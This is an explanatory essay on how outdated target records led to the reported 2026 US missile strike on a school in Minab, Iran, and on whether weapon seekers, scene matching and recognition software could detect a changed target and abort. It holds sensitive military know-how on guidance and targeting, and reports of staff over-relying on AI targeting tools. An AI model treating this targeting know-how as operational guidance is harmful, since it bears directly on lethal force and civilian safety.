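# Whether a weapon can detect that its target has changed, and when it should abort

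## What a weapon is told, what it can check, and when an attack can still be stopped

Armed forces attack fixed places such as depots, bridges and headquarters using a target record, which describes the place's location, function and surroundings and gives the date someone last checked these details. Analysts may write the record years before an attack, and the place can change in the meantime. Some weapons carry cameras or radar that observe the target area as they approach, and some also carry software that recognises objects. It is an open question how often this equipment could detect, before impact, that the place no longer matches the record, and what should then make the weapon turn away.

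Suppose a cruise missile is twenty minutes from a two-storey building that its target record describes as a barracks. The garrison left three years ago and a clinic moved in, but nobody updated the record. The missile's engine, navigation and fuze all work, and it will strike within a few metres of the point the planners chose, but none of this shows whether soldiers still sleep there. Something similar seems to have happened in Minab, Iran, where two US missiles destroyed a school on 28 February 2026, according to unnamed officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

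The barracks entry is stale information, which was true when somebody recorded it but no longer is, unlike wrong information, which was never true. A missed change is an attack that goes ahead even though the record is no longer true. A false abort is the opposite mistake, in which a person or machine stops an attack even though the record is still true.

### From the record to the impact

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) describe the stages before launch in their doctrine for joint targeting. An electronic folder holds the intelligence, planning and legal information on each target. Specialists use this material to derive the aimpoints, which are normally geographic coordinates and, for a precision weapon, a measured point in three dimensions. The folder holds the reasons for the attack, but a coordinate-guided weapon, which flies to a given position without examining what is there, receives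 little more than that position and a route.

An analyst who compares new satellite images with old ones could notice the clinic at this stage, with days or weeks to spare. US doctrine also provides for vetting, in which intelligence agencies review the description of a target. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs reserve it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would strain the agencies' capacity. This is a sensible way to ration analysts' time, but it favours targets that already look doubtful, and a tidy old record of a barracks gives little reason for doubt.

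The next step is approval, in which a board checks the candidate target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. The lawyers and commanders mostly read what others have written, so if nobody has added the clinic to the no-strike list, their target folder still describes a barracks. Before the commander decides, the intelligence agencies should have a chance to raise their concerns again, "especially if considerable time has passed" since validation. The Joint Chiefs don't specify how many days that means.

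According to the Los Angeles Times, analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (the staff who select targets and match weapons to them), lawyers and operational commanders have traditionally all taken part in the process before the order reaches a launch crew. The crew can check the coordinates against the order, but if it is on a ship hundreds of kilometres away, it will rarely have its own view of the building.

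Doctrine is less firm on whether anyone must look at the place again. Militaries distinguish deliberate targeting, against targets planned in advance, from dynamic targeting, against targets that turn up during operations. For planned targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the steps during execution confirm, verify and validate the earlier decisions, and sometimes lead to a change or cancellation. Staff should ask whether a planned target still serves the objectives and whether its location is accurate. The clinic would pass the second check because its location is accurate. But the Joint Chiefs also want identification to continue throughout the engagement, in case a change affects the decision.

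In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2022), Italy takes the narrower view that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during the execution phase. Positive identification means identifying a target from its observed characteristics. On Italy's reading, a planned strike could go from approval to impact without a new observation of the building.

During the flight, new information can come from a drone, a satellite or a person on the ground. If it makes it apparent that the target is not military, the law of armed conflict obliges the attackers to cancel the attack. But the information helps only if it reaches somebody who has both the authority to stop the attack and a way to communicate with the weapon. If the weapon has a seeker, a sensor that observes the target area, the building comes into the seeker's range as the weapon approaches.

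The last abort point is the last moment at which anyone or anything can stop or divert the attack. For a missile with no data link and no means of checking its target, that moment is the launch. It can come much later for a loitering munition, an armed drone that can wait over an area until it attacks or an operator calls it off. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes loitering munitions whose operator can abort until a few seconds before impact. The operator may then make the drone resume waiting, destroy itself or, with some models, return home.

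A few seconds may not be enough time to stop an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs three seconds to recognise a stretcher at the door and one second to react, and that the drone needs two seconds to pull away. The last abort point is then two seconds before impact, but the image showing the stretcher must reach the operator at least six seconds before impact. The sharpest images, taken from close by, arrive when there is least time to act on them.

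### What kind of error there is to notice

In the clinic example, the error is about function. NATO applies the word "target" to structures as well as to people and areas, and a structure can stay the same while its use becomes civilian. The evidence for such a change is indirect. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) describes a fence and a separate entrance in 2016 satellite images of the Minab site. Such features suggest a new use but don't prove it. But a change of function usually lasts. If the clinic has been there for three years, yesterday's photograph is nearly as good as a live one, and people can catch the error long before launch.

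The problem is different when civilians have arrived at a real military target, such as a family sheltering in the gatehouse of an occupied garrison. The record of the site's function is still accurate, but the decision to attack now depends on who is there and how much harm the attack would do to them. A photograph from the day before is almost useless for this, so the observation has to be made late in the timeline. Boulanin and Verbruggen's 2017 survey reported that existing recognition software could not detect whether civilians or civilian objects surrounded a target. That finding provides a baseline but does not establish what newer systems can do.

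A record can also have been wrong from the start. An analyst may have mistaken a boarding school for a barracks, for example. The building hasn't changed, so old and new images agree, and a seeker that compares it with a stored picture will find an excellent match. Only evidence independent of the original identification can expose the mistake. This kind of error does happen. The Los Angeles Times attributes the US drone strike that killed 10 civilians in Kabul in August 2021 to a misidentification.

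So asking whether a weapon can detect that its target has changed doesn't cover every way an attack can go wrong. Better change detection would help with the clinic but not with the boarding school. It would help the family in the gatehouse only if the software treated the presence of people as a change worth reporting.

### Against the record, or against the training data

The phrase "the weapon notices that something is off" can refer to two different comparisons. One is between the scene and the target record, to check whether the place still looks and functions as the record describes. The other is between the scene and the images used to train the weapon's recognition program. Such a program, called a classifier, learns from examples to assign each image to one of a fixed set of categories. Snow, smoke or an unfamiliar style of building can make the images it receives in use differ from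 those examples, and engineers call this difference distribution shift. Out-of-distribution detection refers to methods by which a model flags inputs unlike its training data.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. The clinic may look like thousands of buildings in the training data, so an out-of-distribution alarm correctly stays silent even though the record is three years out of date. If the building were still a garrison but had snow on its roof, the image might be unlike anything in the training data and trigger the alarm, even though every line of the record was true. If the decision to abort depended on the alarm alone, the weapon would miss the change in the first case and falsely abort in the second.

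Older software makes an even simpler comparison. As Boulanin and Verbruggen explain, target recognition has worked the same way since the 1970s: the program checks whether a signature, such as the shape and height of a tank, matches a template in its library. A match is evidence that the object is a tank, but not that it is the tank in the record or that its crew hasn't abandoned it. Machine learning can replace the hand-made template with learned features, but it is then uncertain how the system will react to input very different from its training data.

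The amount of data used to train a weapon is sometimes public. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose image recogniser was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 frames. They calculate that this is only about 9.25 hours of film at 24 frames per second, or 3.7 hours at 60, and doubt that it is enough. The conversion is a little unfair, because variety is what matters for distribution shift, and 800,000 well-chosen stills could be far more varied than nine hours of continuous footage. Wood and colleagues grant that the developers probably chose the frames with care. However many frames it was trained on, though, the recogniser could not learn from them what a particular building was being used for on a particular day.

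To compare its target with the record on board, a weapon would need the record to include details that a sensor can observe. Camera images could show that a description such as "vehicle sheds along the north wall, a guarded gate, no public entrance" is wrong, but they couldn't test the label "barracks" by itself. Planners could then attach an abort condition, a rule set before launch that makes the weapon stop, divert or ask a person when the sensor's observations don't match the description.

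### Four arrangements

How much of this is possible depends on the weapon and on who is connected to it.

| Arrangement | Instructions before the attack | What can observe the target on the approach | Who or what can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-guided weapon | A position and a route | Nothing on board | People with a data link to the weapon, if it has one |
| Weapon with a seeker and a remote operator | A target or an area to search | The seeker, with a person watching its images | The operator, while the link holds |
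| Autonomous weapon | An area and the types of target to attack | The seeker and recognition software | Abort conditions, and a supervisor if there is a link |
| Crewed aircraft | An order, coordinates, usually some description | The crew and the aircraft's sensors | The crew until release; afterwards it depends on the weapon |

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) takes as standard the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". A weapon can meet that definition even while a supervisor watches it and can override it. Lundgren and Wood object that the definition is very broad and covers even landmines. They recommend stating which functions a system performs autonomously: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, deciding to attack, attacking,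 or assessing the result. This description is more useful when a target may have changed. If a drone only tracks a building that a person has just examined, that person judges what the building is used for, but if the drone finds and selects the building itself, someone has to put that judgement into its instructions beforehand.

Wood and colleagues point out that autonomy in this sense is also much older than the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that Boulanin and Verbruggen trace to the decades after the 1982 Lebanon war, searches a set area for radar emissions and attacks their source with no person in the loop. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile searches an area for armoured vehicles and can reportedly use radar images to rule out buses, cars and buildings. Before launch, its operator has to judge whether there are civilians in the area. That judgement has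 to remain true throughout the flight unless someone uses the optional laser guidance.

Ordinary guided munitions have less autonomy than this, because people choose the target and the automation only carries out the attack. Most loitering munitions in the 2017 survey were remotely controlled, and only four models in service could find, track and attack a target entirely on their own.

An attack can also switch from one arrangement to another in mid-flight. Ukrainian firms now sell modules for what the industry calls "last mile" autonomy, which Wood and colleagues describe as a fallback for when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Until the link is cut, a person can call off the attack. Afterwards, only the weapon's onboard rules can stop it, unless the link returns. The human last abort point therefore comes earlier, at the moment of jamming, which nobody on the attacking side chose.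 Similarly, an aircraft's crew may look carefully at a building before releasing a coordinate-guided bomb, but the bomb will not respond to anything that arrives there while it falls.

A missile with no AI on board and an autonomous drone can therefore both destroy the clinic. The missile has no sensor that examines the building, so better image recognition in other weapons would not help. Preventing the strike requires a corrected target record or a data link to someone with fresh information. The drone may have a sharp image of the clinic, and its classifier may correctly label it a two-storey building. But its instructions don't include an observable difference between a barracks and a clinic, or a rule for what to do if it sees the wrong one. There may be no such difference visible from the air, in which case the drone's camera would not help either.

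## How target information becomes out of date before launch

A US target record still described the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab as a military building years after it became a school. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Pentagon has not published its investigation of the strike, so most of the evidence about how this happened comes from unnamed officials. They differ on several details but agree that the intelligence was out of date.

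### A school on the edge of a naval base

Satellite images date the physical changes fairly well. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues report in *U.S. at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* that a fence went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and painted the walls blue and pink. The school's opening date is less clear. ProPublica reports that maps had marked the building as a school since at least 2013, so children may have been studying there before the fence went up.

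The school's existence was public knowledge. Livingstone (2026) writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that it was fewer than 100 yards from the naval installation. The version of her article in Air Force Times, citing Reuters, adds that the school had its own website and was active on social media. LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026), a Greek summary of a CNN report, says that images from December 2025 showed dozens of people playing in the yard.

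At least one US analyst noticed the changes to the building while looking through possible future targets in Iran, and in 2019 entered a remark about them in a digital intelligence tool, people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* carries their account. The tool wasn't linked to the official database that planners use to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. The article also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery.

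Seven years before the strike was early 2019, when the fence had already stood for at least two years. If the seven-year figure is right, the images were recent enough to show the fence and the new entrances, so old images can't be the whole explanation. The description of the building's function was probably older than the images. Aydogan (2026), summarising CNN's reporting, writes that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets, including the data on the IRGC site, was more than ten years old. An analyst can look at a new image of a building without updating the old description, and this seems to have happened more than once in Minab.

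### The strike and the count of the dead

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, officers at US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters responsible for operations against Iran, were attacking the naval base. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told Barnes and colleagues that these officers had created the coordinates from outdated data. It came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which had labelled the school building as a military target. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* puts the first strikes at roughly 10:45 on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian working week. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles, which have no pilot who might have noticed the playground, hit the school, according to the officials cited in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

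Counts of the dead differ. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults. According to Barnes and colleagues, Iranian officials said at least 175 people died, most of them children. Livingstone attributes a figure of at least 168 people to UN and Iranian officials. The number 168 refers only to children in one count but to all the dead in another, which suggests that someone misreported it.

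Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives a lower total from Amnesty International of 156 people killed, including 120 children. In November, the Spanish news agency EFE listed 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). These also add up to 156, although the two counts may share a source. Bloomberg reported in October that more than 150 people had died, including at least 123 children. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of the names to details on body bags and caskets, which confirms individual deaths but none of the totals.

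### A report that the Pentagon has not released

Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to conduct it. Centcom received the general's findings in April, according to the Los Angeles Times. A US official told Cohen that Centcom then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

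Other sources told Cohen that commanders had also failed to order a standard review of the strike. After a notable strike, DIA analysts almost always go through all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence, but by early July nobody had asked them to. The official said the independent investigation replaced this review. Cohen's sources thought the two could have run at the same time, and that commanders who were still launching strikes could have used the lessons.

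In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so those 30 days would not yet have started. Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

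For now the account depends on leaks, reported by more than one newsroom. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting separately told the Washington Post that the initial inquiry pointed to US forces (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Cooper also linked the impact to a US attack in House testimony in May. The evidence for US responsibility and for outdated intelligence is therefore strong, but claims about who saw which warning are harder to check.

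### The databases, and which records get checked first

The official store of target records is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office cited its "long-standing deficiencies". The Pentagon plans to replace it with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which would automate more of the work. Both systems are now in use, but the Los Angeles Times reports that the move to MARS is years behind schedule and that authoritative targeting data still relies on MIDB. At least two of the systems analysts use to write remarks about images have historically not been connected to MIDB.

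MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists. A neglected entry can therefore leave a building available as a target and give nobody a reason to list it as protected. According to ProPublica, a key question is whether the Minab school was on the no-strike list.

People are supposed to make up for these weaknesses. When DIA data is old, intelligence officers should check it against images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and examines satellite pictures, according to Barnes and colleagues. Errors can also be caught in vetting, an optional stage in which reviewers look at any new imagery and at disagreements over what a target is, former intelligence officials told Bloomberg. One of the officials called it "unthinkable" that a commander would skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom did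 vet targets before the war, but the reviewers may not have looked closely at this building, and the 2019 remark was in a system that the targeting database couldn't draw on.

As the war approached, analysts had more records than they could update. Aydogan reports that they updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and fixed ones last. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, the news agency Xinhua's Chinese summary of CNN's report, 袁 (2026) writes that the first group included missile launchers and aircraft, which analysts saw as the most direct threat to US forces. 袁 also describes constant pressure from senior Pentagon officials to produce targets quickly.

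The order makes sense if the main worry is missing the enemy. The recorded position of a mobile launcher may be useless within hours, whereas the coordinates of a building stay correct for decades. But the building's function can change while its coordinates stay the same, which endangers civilians who have moved in. Peacetime priorities had a similar effect because, as Barnes and colleagues note, the DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

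Clearing a backlog of outdated target records takes a lot of work. In the mid-2010s, some target data for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017, the intelligence agencies began to refresh several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and updating the critical information took more than a year. In Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and analysts could hardly have updated that many records properly in the last weeks before it.

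Under a Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm, specialists would have mapped schools, hospitals and other civilian places months before a campaign and updated the no-strike list. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration cut Centcom's team of specialists from ten people to one, and later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran war. Officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* said that none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site.

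### How quickly a record ages

A simple model shows how the risk grows with the age of a record. Let *r* be the chance per year that a site changes its function, and let *t* be the number of years since someone last checked that function. If *r* is constant, the chance that the site goes through all *t* years unchanged is exp(−*rt*). The chance that the record is stale is therefore

1 − exp(−*rt*).

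Suppose *r* is 1% and the last check was seven years ago. Then *rt* is 0.07, exp(−0.07) is about 0.932, and the chance that the record is stale is 6.8%. In a list of 1,000 such records, about 68 would describe places that had changed their function. The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Yearly chance of a change (*r*) | Stale after 1 year | Stale after 7 years | Stale after 10 years | Age at which the risk reaches 1% |
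|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | about 10 years |
| 1% | 1.0% | 6.8% | 9.5% | about 1 year |
| 5% | 4.9% | 29.5% | 39.3% | about 10 weeks |

The rate at which sites change use must vary greatly by type. A missile silo is hard to use for anything else, but offices and barracks can easily change hands, and an army can wall off a building at the edge of a base and give it to the town. An armed group may use a rented house as its headquarters for only a few weeks. A single age limit for all target records would therefore be too strict for silos and far too loose for houses.

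The rate at which records become out of date also changes over time. An army that closes a garrison may give up a dozen buildings at once, so stale records tend to come in clusters. In wartime, soldiers leave buildings that they expect the enemy to bomb, and displaced families look for shelter wherever they can find it. A rate estimated in peacetime would be too low for these conditions.

The model is only useful if *t* is counted from the last time someone checked what the target was used for. In Minab, again with *r* at 1%, counting from the seven-year-old imagery gives a risk of 6.8%, but counting from the underlying intelligence, which was more than ten years old, gives at least 9.5%. A new photograph resets *t* only if someone uses it to check again.

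A record's age is also weak evidence compared with what the analyst saw in 2019. Suppose, again for illustration, that a new fence, separate entrances and a playground appear at 60% of buildings that have passed to civilian use and at 3% of those that haven't. If the chance of a stale record was 6.8% before anyone looked, Bayes' rule raises it to about 59% once an analyst has seen these features. The exact numbers don't matter much. The analyst's remark was in the tool that had no link to the database.

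### When the record was never true

In 1999, during the Kosovo war, a US airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had misidentified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site and ordered the strike. Barnes and colleagues call this the biggest misstep of the war and compare it with Minab because old data played a part in both.

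The comparison is fair as far as the causes go. Outdated maps contributed to the mistake in Belgrade, and George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". But the Minab record was out of date, because the building had once been part of a base, while the Belgrade record had given the wrong location for the arms agency from the start.

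The ageing model leaves out this kind of error because it sets the risk at zero for a new record. To include it, let *q* be the chance that a record was wrong from the start. The chance that the record is false for either reason is then 1 − (1 − *q*)exp(−*rt*). If *q* is also 1%, the seven-year figure rises from 6.8% to 7.7%, and a new record has a 1% chance of being false.

The two errors need different checks. In Minab, anyone who compared images from 2013 and 2016 could see that something had changed. The embassy was more like the boarding school mistaken for a barracks, because newer pictures would not have helped unless someone had questioned how the CIA had identified the building.

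### Warnings that commanders set aside

Straight Arrow News, summarising CNN's July report, writes that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were outdated and needed review, and it names the databases as MIDB and MARS. Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* quotes CNN as saying the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". LiFO adds that a senior officer had to approve a site before it could go on the strike list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders went ahead anyway, and two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

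According to these unnamed sources, the systems had already flagged the problem, and people with the authority to wait chose not to. If that account is right, better software for measuring the age of a record would not have prevented the strike. Centcom has declined to comment on the account.

Officers can come to override such warnings when hundreds of records carry the same alert and they can't tell from it which one describes a school. With the illustrative figures above, about 93 of every 100 seven-year-old records would still be accurate, so an officer who approved them all would usually be right. To find the other seven, someone would have to look at recent images of each site. In Minab, the images from December 2025 would have been enough to raise serious doubt.

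### Did AI contribute?

In March, officials told Barnes and colleagues that investigators had considered AI models and other software as a possible cause. They thought new technology was unlikely to be to blame and suspected ordinary human error. Former military officials went further in comments to the news site Semafor, quoted by Air Force Times: "Humans — not AI — are to blame". They blamed outdated data that people had curated and fed into the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's targeting platform.

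Palantir built Maven, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence in one interface and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Maven also works with Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Reports differ on what Claude does. Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications, while Barnes and colleagues write that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

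A later Bloomberg investigation, published in September, reported a larger role for AI. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said investigators had found over-reliance on AI, faulty intelligence and dated imagery. Some Centcom staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to the Hindustan Times. Zee News adds that preparing a list of proposed targets could take staff hours in earlier conflicts, but that much of this work took minutes with Maven. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software to be at fault.

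Both accounts can be true. In both, people let the record go out of date and no algorithm mistook the school for a barracks, so Maven's measured accuracy at recognising objects matters little here. The officials cited by Bloomberg add that their colleagues missed the error because they thought the software was checking for it. Palantir's reply fits this explanation quite well. If Maven was not meant to find bad intelligence but some of its users believed it was, then nobody was checking for it in the minutes that the new process allowed.

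This is harder to reconcile with CNN's report. Some staff apparently relied on software to warn them, while commanders set aside warnings from other software. Perhaps the warnings in MIDB and MARS did not appear in Maven, or perhaps senior officers saw them and the staff below them didn't. The Pentagon's report could settle this. If the warnings never reached the staff, the Pentagon needs to connect its systems; otherwise, it needs to change who may override a warning and on what evidence.

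### Checking records against public maps

Some targeting experts hope that more automation will reduce such errors. A program could compare each target record with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Pentagon has introduced a similar project that uses AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. After the strike, Palantir also added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these tools had already found some anomalies.

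Comparing the target record with public maps would probably have caught the error at Minab, since maps had marked the building as a school for more than a decade. The comparison might also catch some records that were wrong from the start, because the people who label public maps don't rely on the military's original identification. But public maps also have errors and gaps, and outdated maps contributed to the error in Belgrade. A blank space on a map is poor evidence that a building is military.

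The map check would have to come before launch, while analysts still have time to investigate a mismatch and before anyone has to ask whether a missile in flight can be recalled. It would also need a rule that prevents officers from approving a target until the mismatch is explained. Without that rule, the check would only add another warning to the ones that commanders in the Iran campaign had already set aside.

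## What a weapon's sensors can show about a changed target

After launch, nobody has time to compare a target record with a public map, so new evidence about the target has to come from sensors. These can be on the weapon itself, or on a drone or satellite whose operators can still communicate with the weapon. Many guided weapons have sensors that measure only the weapon's own position. Others carry cameras, but engineers designed most of these to find the target, not to check whether it is still a valid target.

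### Guidance by position

Riedel (2010), in a technical journal of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, divides steering a missile into three questions: "Where am I?" (navigation), "How do I get there?" (guidance) and "How do I make it happen?" (control). All three concern the missile's own movement, not what is at the aimpoint.

Inertial guidance is the oldest way for a weapon to navigate. Instruments measure every turn and change of speed after launch, and a computer adds these up to estimate the weapon's position. Small errors accumulate, so the estimate gets worse the longer the weapon flies. *Mission Re-Planning for Standoff Weapons*, a 1997 conference paper by Henne and Baker, explains that a satellite receiver can correct this drift by continually updating the estimate. If the satellite signal drops out, the inertial system is accurate enough to continue alone for a short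 time.

Henne and Baker worried about drift partly because military targets often stand next to civilian or religious buildings, which an inaccurate weapon might hit. Satellite guidance reduces that danger, but if the planners have put the aimpoint on the civilian building itself, better accuracy makes a hit on it more likely.

### Matching a stored picture

Some missiles observe the ground on the way to their targets. Irani and Christ's *Image Processing for Tomahawk Scene Matching* (1994) describes three ways in which the US Tomahawk cruise missile corrected its inertial estimate of its position, including satellite positioning and terrain contour matching. Terrain contour matching compares the height of the ground below the missile with a stored elevation map. It couldn't reveal that an old barracks had become a school, because the building's height would be the same.

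The most precise of the three was the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC), which Carr and Sobek (1980), in *Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator (DSMAC)*, had described as a concept for autonomous missile guidance. DSMAC compares a live image of the ground with a stored one, so it might seem able to detect that a place has changed. It works as follows:

1. Weeks or months before the flight, an analyst selects a suitable scene from reconnaissance images. Software converts the picture to a view from directly above.
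2. The software averages neighbouring pixels to lower the resolution and subtracts the local average brightness. It then makes each pixel white if it was brighter than its surroundings and black if it was darker. The result is the reference map that goes into the missile.
3. As the missile nears the scene, a video camera takes a series of short exposures, with a strobe light at night. The onboard processor turns each frame into black and white in the same way.
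4. The processor places the frame over the map at every possible position and counts the matching pixels. At a wrong position about half of them match by chance, and at the right position more of them do.
5. A single frame can score highest in the wrong place, so the processor combines several. The older version, Block II, needed at least two out of three successive positions to agree with the missile's known motion. Block IIA shifts the scores from each frame to allow for that motion and adds them together, so the right position can stand out even if no single frame reveals it.
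6. The processor passes the position to the navigation system.

If the frame has *N* pixels, the score at each position is simply

(number of pixels with the same colour in frame and map) / *N*.

A made-up example shows how little a change at the target affects this score. Suppose the frame is 100 by 100 pixels, each covering a 4 m square of ground, and 7,500 of the 10,000 pixels match at the right position. Somebody then turns a 20 m by 16 m part of a yard into a sports field, which covers 20 pixels. Even if all 20 matched before and none match now, the score only falls from 75% to 74.8%. The missile will find its position as easily as before, which is what its designers intended.

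The matcher has to be this tolerant because shadows, haze and foliage all change in the months between the reconnaissance picture and the flight, and a matcher that failed whenever they changed would be useless for navigation. Irani and Christ write that details of shape or local contrast rarely contribute to a match, and that the pattern of features across the whole frame identifies the position. But a playground or a new entrance is this kind of detail, so the processing removes much of the evidence for a change of use before the comparison begins.

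A poor match is also weak evidence that the target has changed. Irani and Christ show photographs of an urban area with many trees, taken before and after the leaves fell. A map made from the summer photograph would probably not match reliably in winter, even if every building still had the same use. When Block II found no consistent position, it supplied no position update. The scenes used for matching are also places along the missile's route, and they need not include the target.

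The same camera can also show that a target has changed if people have time to study its pictures. Engineers recorded the full video on test flights in which an aircraft carried the equipment, then corrected the geometry of each frame and joined the frames into one large image. They could compare this image with the original reconnaissance picture to find what had changed. In some areas, the pixels had the opposite colour from the map in every frame. Random noise would have made them match about half the time, so a constant mismatch suggests a real difference in the scene or its lighting. Irani and Christ note that such video was not recorded aboard missiles.

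The Tomahawk programme also checked its maps for changes before flights. At planned intervals, analysts compared a current reconnaissance image with the one used to make the map, and made a new map if the differences were large enough to affect navigation. An analyst might have noticed a new playground, but wouldn't have needed to report it as long as the map still worked.

### Seekers, and the people who watch their images

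A seeker is more promising because it observes the target area itself. Henne and Baker distinguish seekers by who or what interprets the scene. In a cued weapon, the seeker follows a signal, such as a coded laser spot, wherever it falls. Somebody within sight of the target points the laser, and only that person can notice that soldiers have left the building.

Other weapons send television or infrared video to an operator, who uses photographs, maps or diagrams from the planners to help find the target and the aimpoint. Henne and Baker write that the operator must then "simply fly the weapon to the point on the target previously designated". This checks whether it is the right building. If the photographs are out of date, the operator may notice a difference, but if the video shows the same walls and roof, the operator can confirm only that the weapon has reached the recorded address.

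An autonomous seeker's software recognises the target from a model prepared by planners. According to Henne and Baker, the model has to work from different approach angles, in different weather, through smoke and with part of the target already destroyed. As in scene matching, the software therefore has to accept a wide range of appearances as the same target. It could still abort the attack if the building had vanished or looked completely different. A barracks that had become a clinic without any change to the building would probably be well within the range it accepts.

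### How much detail, and how much time

An illustrative camera shows what a seeker could resolve. Suppose its image is 640 pixels wide and its field of view is 10 degrees. At a distance *d*, the width of ground in view is

2*d* × tan(5°),

which is about 350 m at 2 km. Each pixel then covers about 0.55 m. A sports field 20 m long spans some 36 pixels, so software could detect its outline. A child seen from above is perhaps 0.3 m across and covers less than one.

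A missile flying at 240 m/s takes about eight seconds to cover those 2 km. The image becomes sharper on the way, but it also covers less ground:

| Distance | Time left at 240 m/s | Width in view | Ground per pixel | 20 m sports field | Child seen from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 8.3 s | 350 m | 0.55 m | 36 pixels | 0.5 pixels |
| 1 km | 4.2 s | 175 m | 0.27 m | 73 pixels | 1 pixel |
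| 500 m | 2.1 s | 87 m | 0.14 m | 146 pixels | 2 pixels |
| 250 m | 1.0 s | 44 m | 0.07 m | 293 pixels | 4 pixels |

At 2 km from the target, the camera could show how the building relates to the neighbouring base, such as whether a wall separates them or a road leads to a different gate. At 250 m it could show a child in the yard, but most of the surroundings are out of view and one second remains before impact.

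In the earlier example of a stretcher at a clinic door, the operator and the drone together needed six seconds to recognise the stretcher, react and pull away. If this faster missile also needed six seconds, the operator would have to recognise the stretcher in an image taken from 1,440 m, in which each pixel covers 0.39 m. A two-metre stretcher would be about five pixels long, too few for most people to recognise it.

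A camera with a one-degree field of view would show ten times as much detail at the same distance, but it would cover only a tenth of the width and would have to point in exactly the right direction. A slower weapon, such as a small drone flying at 20 m/s, takes 100 seconds to cover the same 2 km, which is long enough for a person to look properly and perhaps ask somebody else. The eight-second limit therefore applies to fast weapons that observe the target only on their final approach.

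### Deciding that something has changed

Even a sharp image needs a rule for deciding which differences matter. Statisticians treat this as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the first, H₀, the scene still fits the target record. Under H₁, it no longer does. If *x* is the sensor's observation, the evidence that it provides is the likelihood ratio:

*L*(*x*) = P(*x* | H₁) / P(*x* | H₀).

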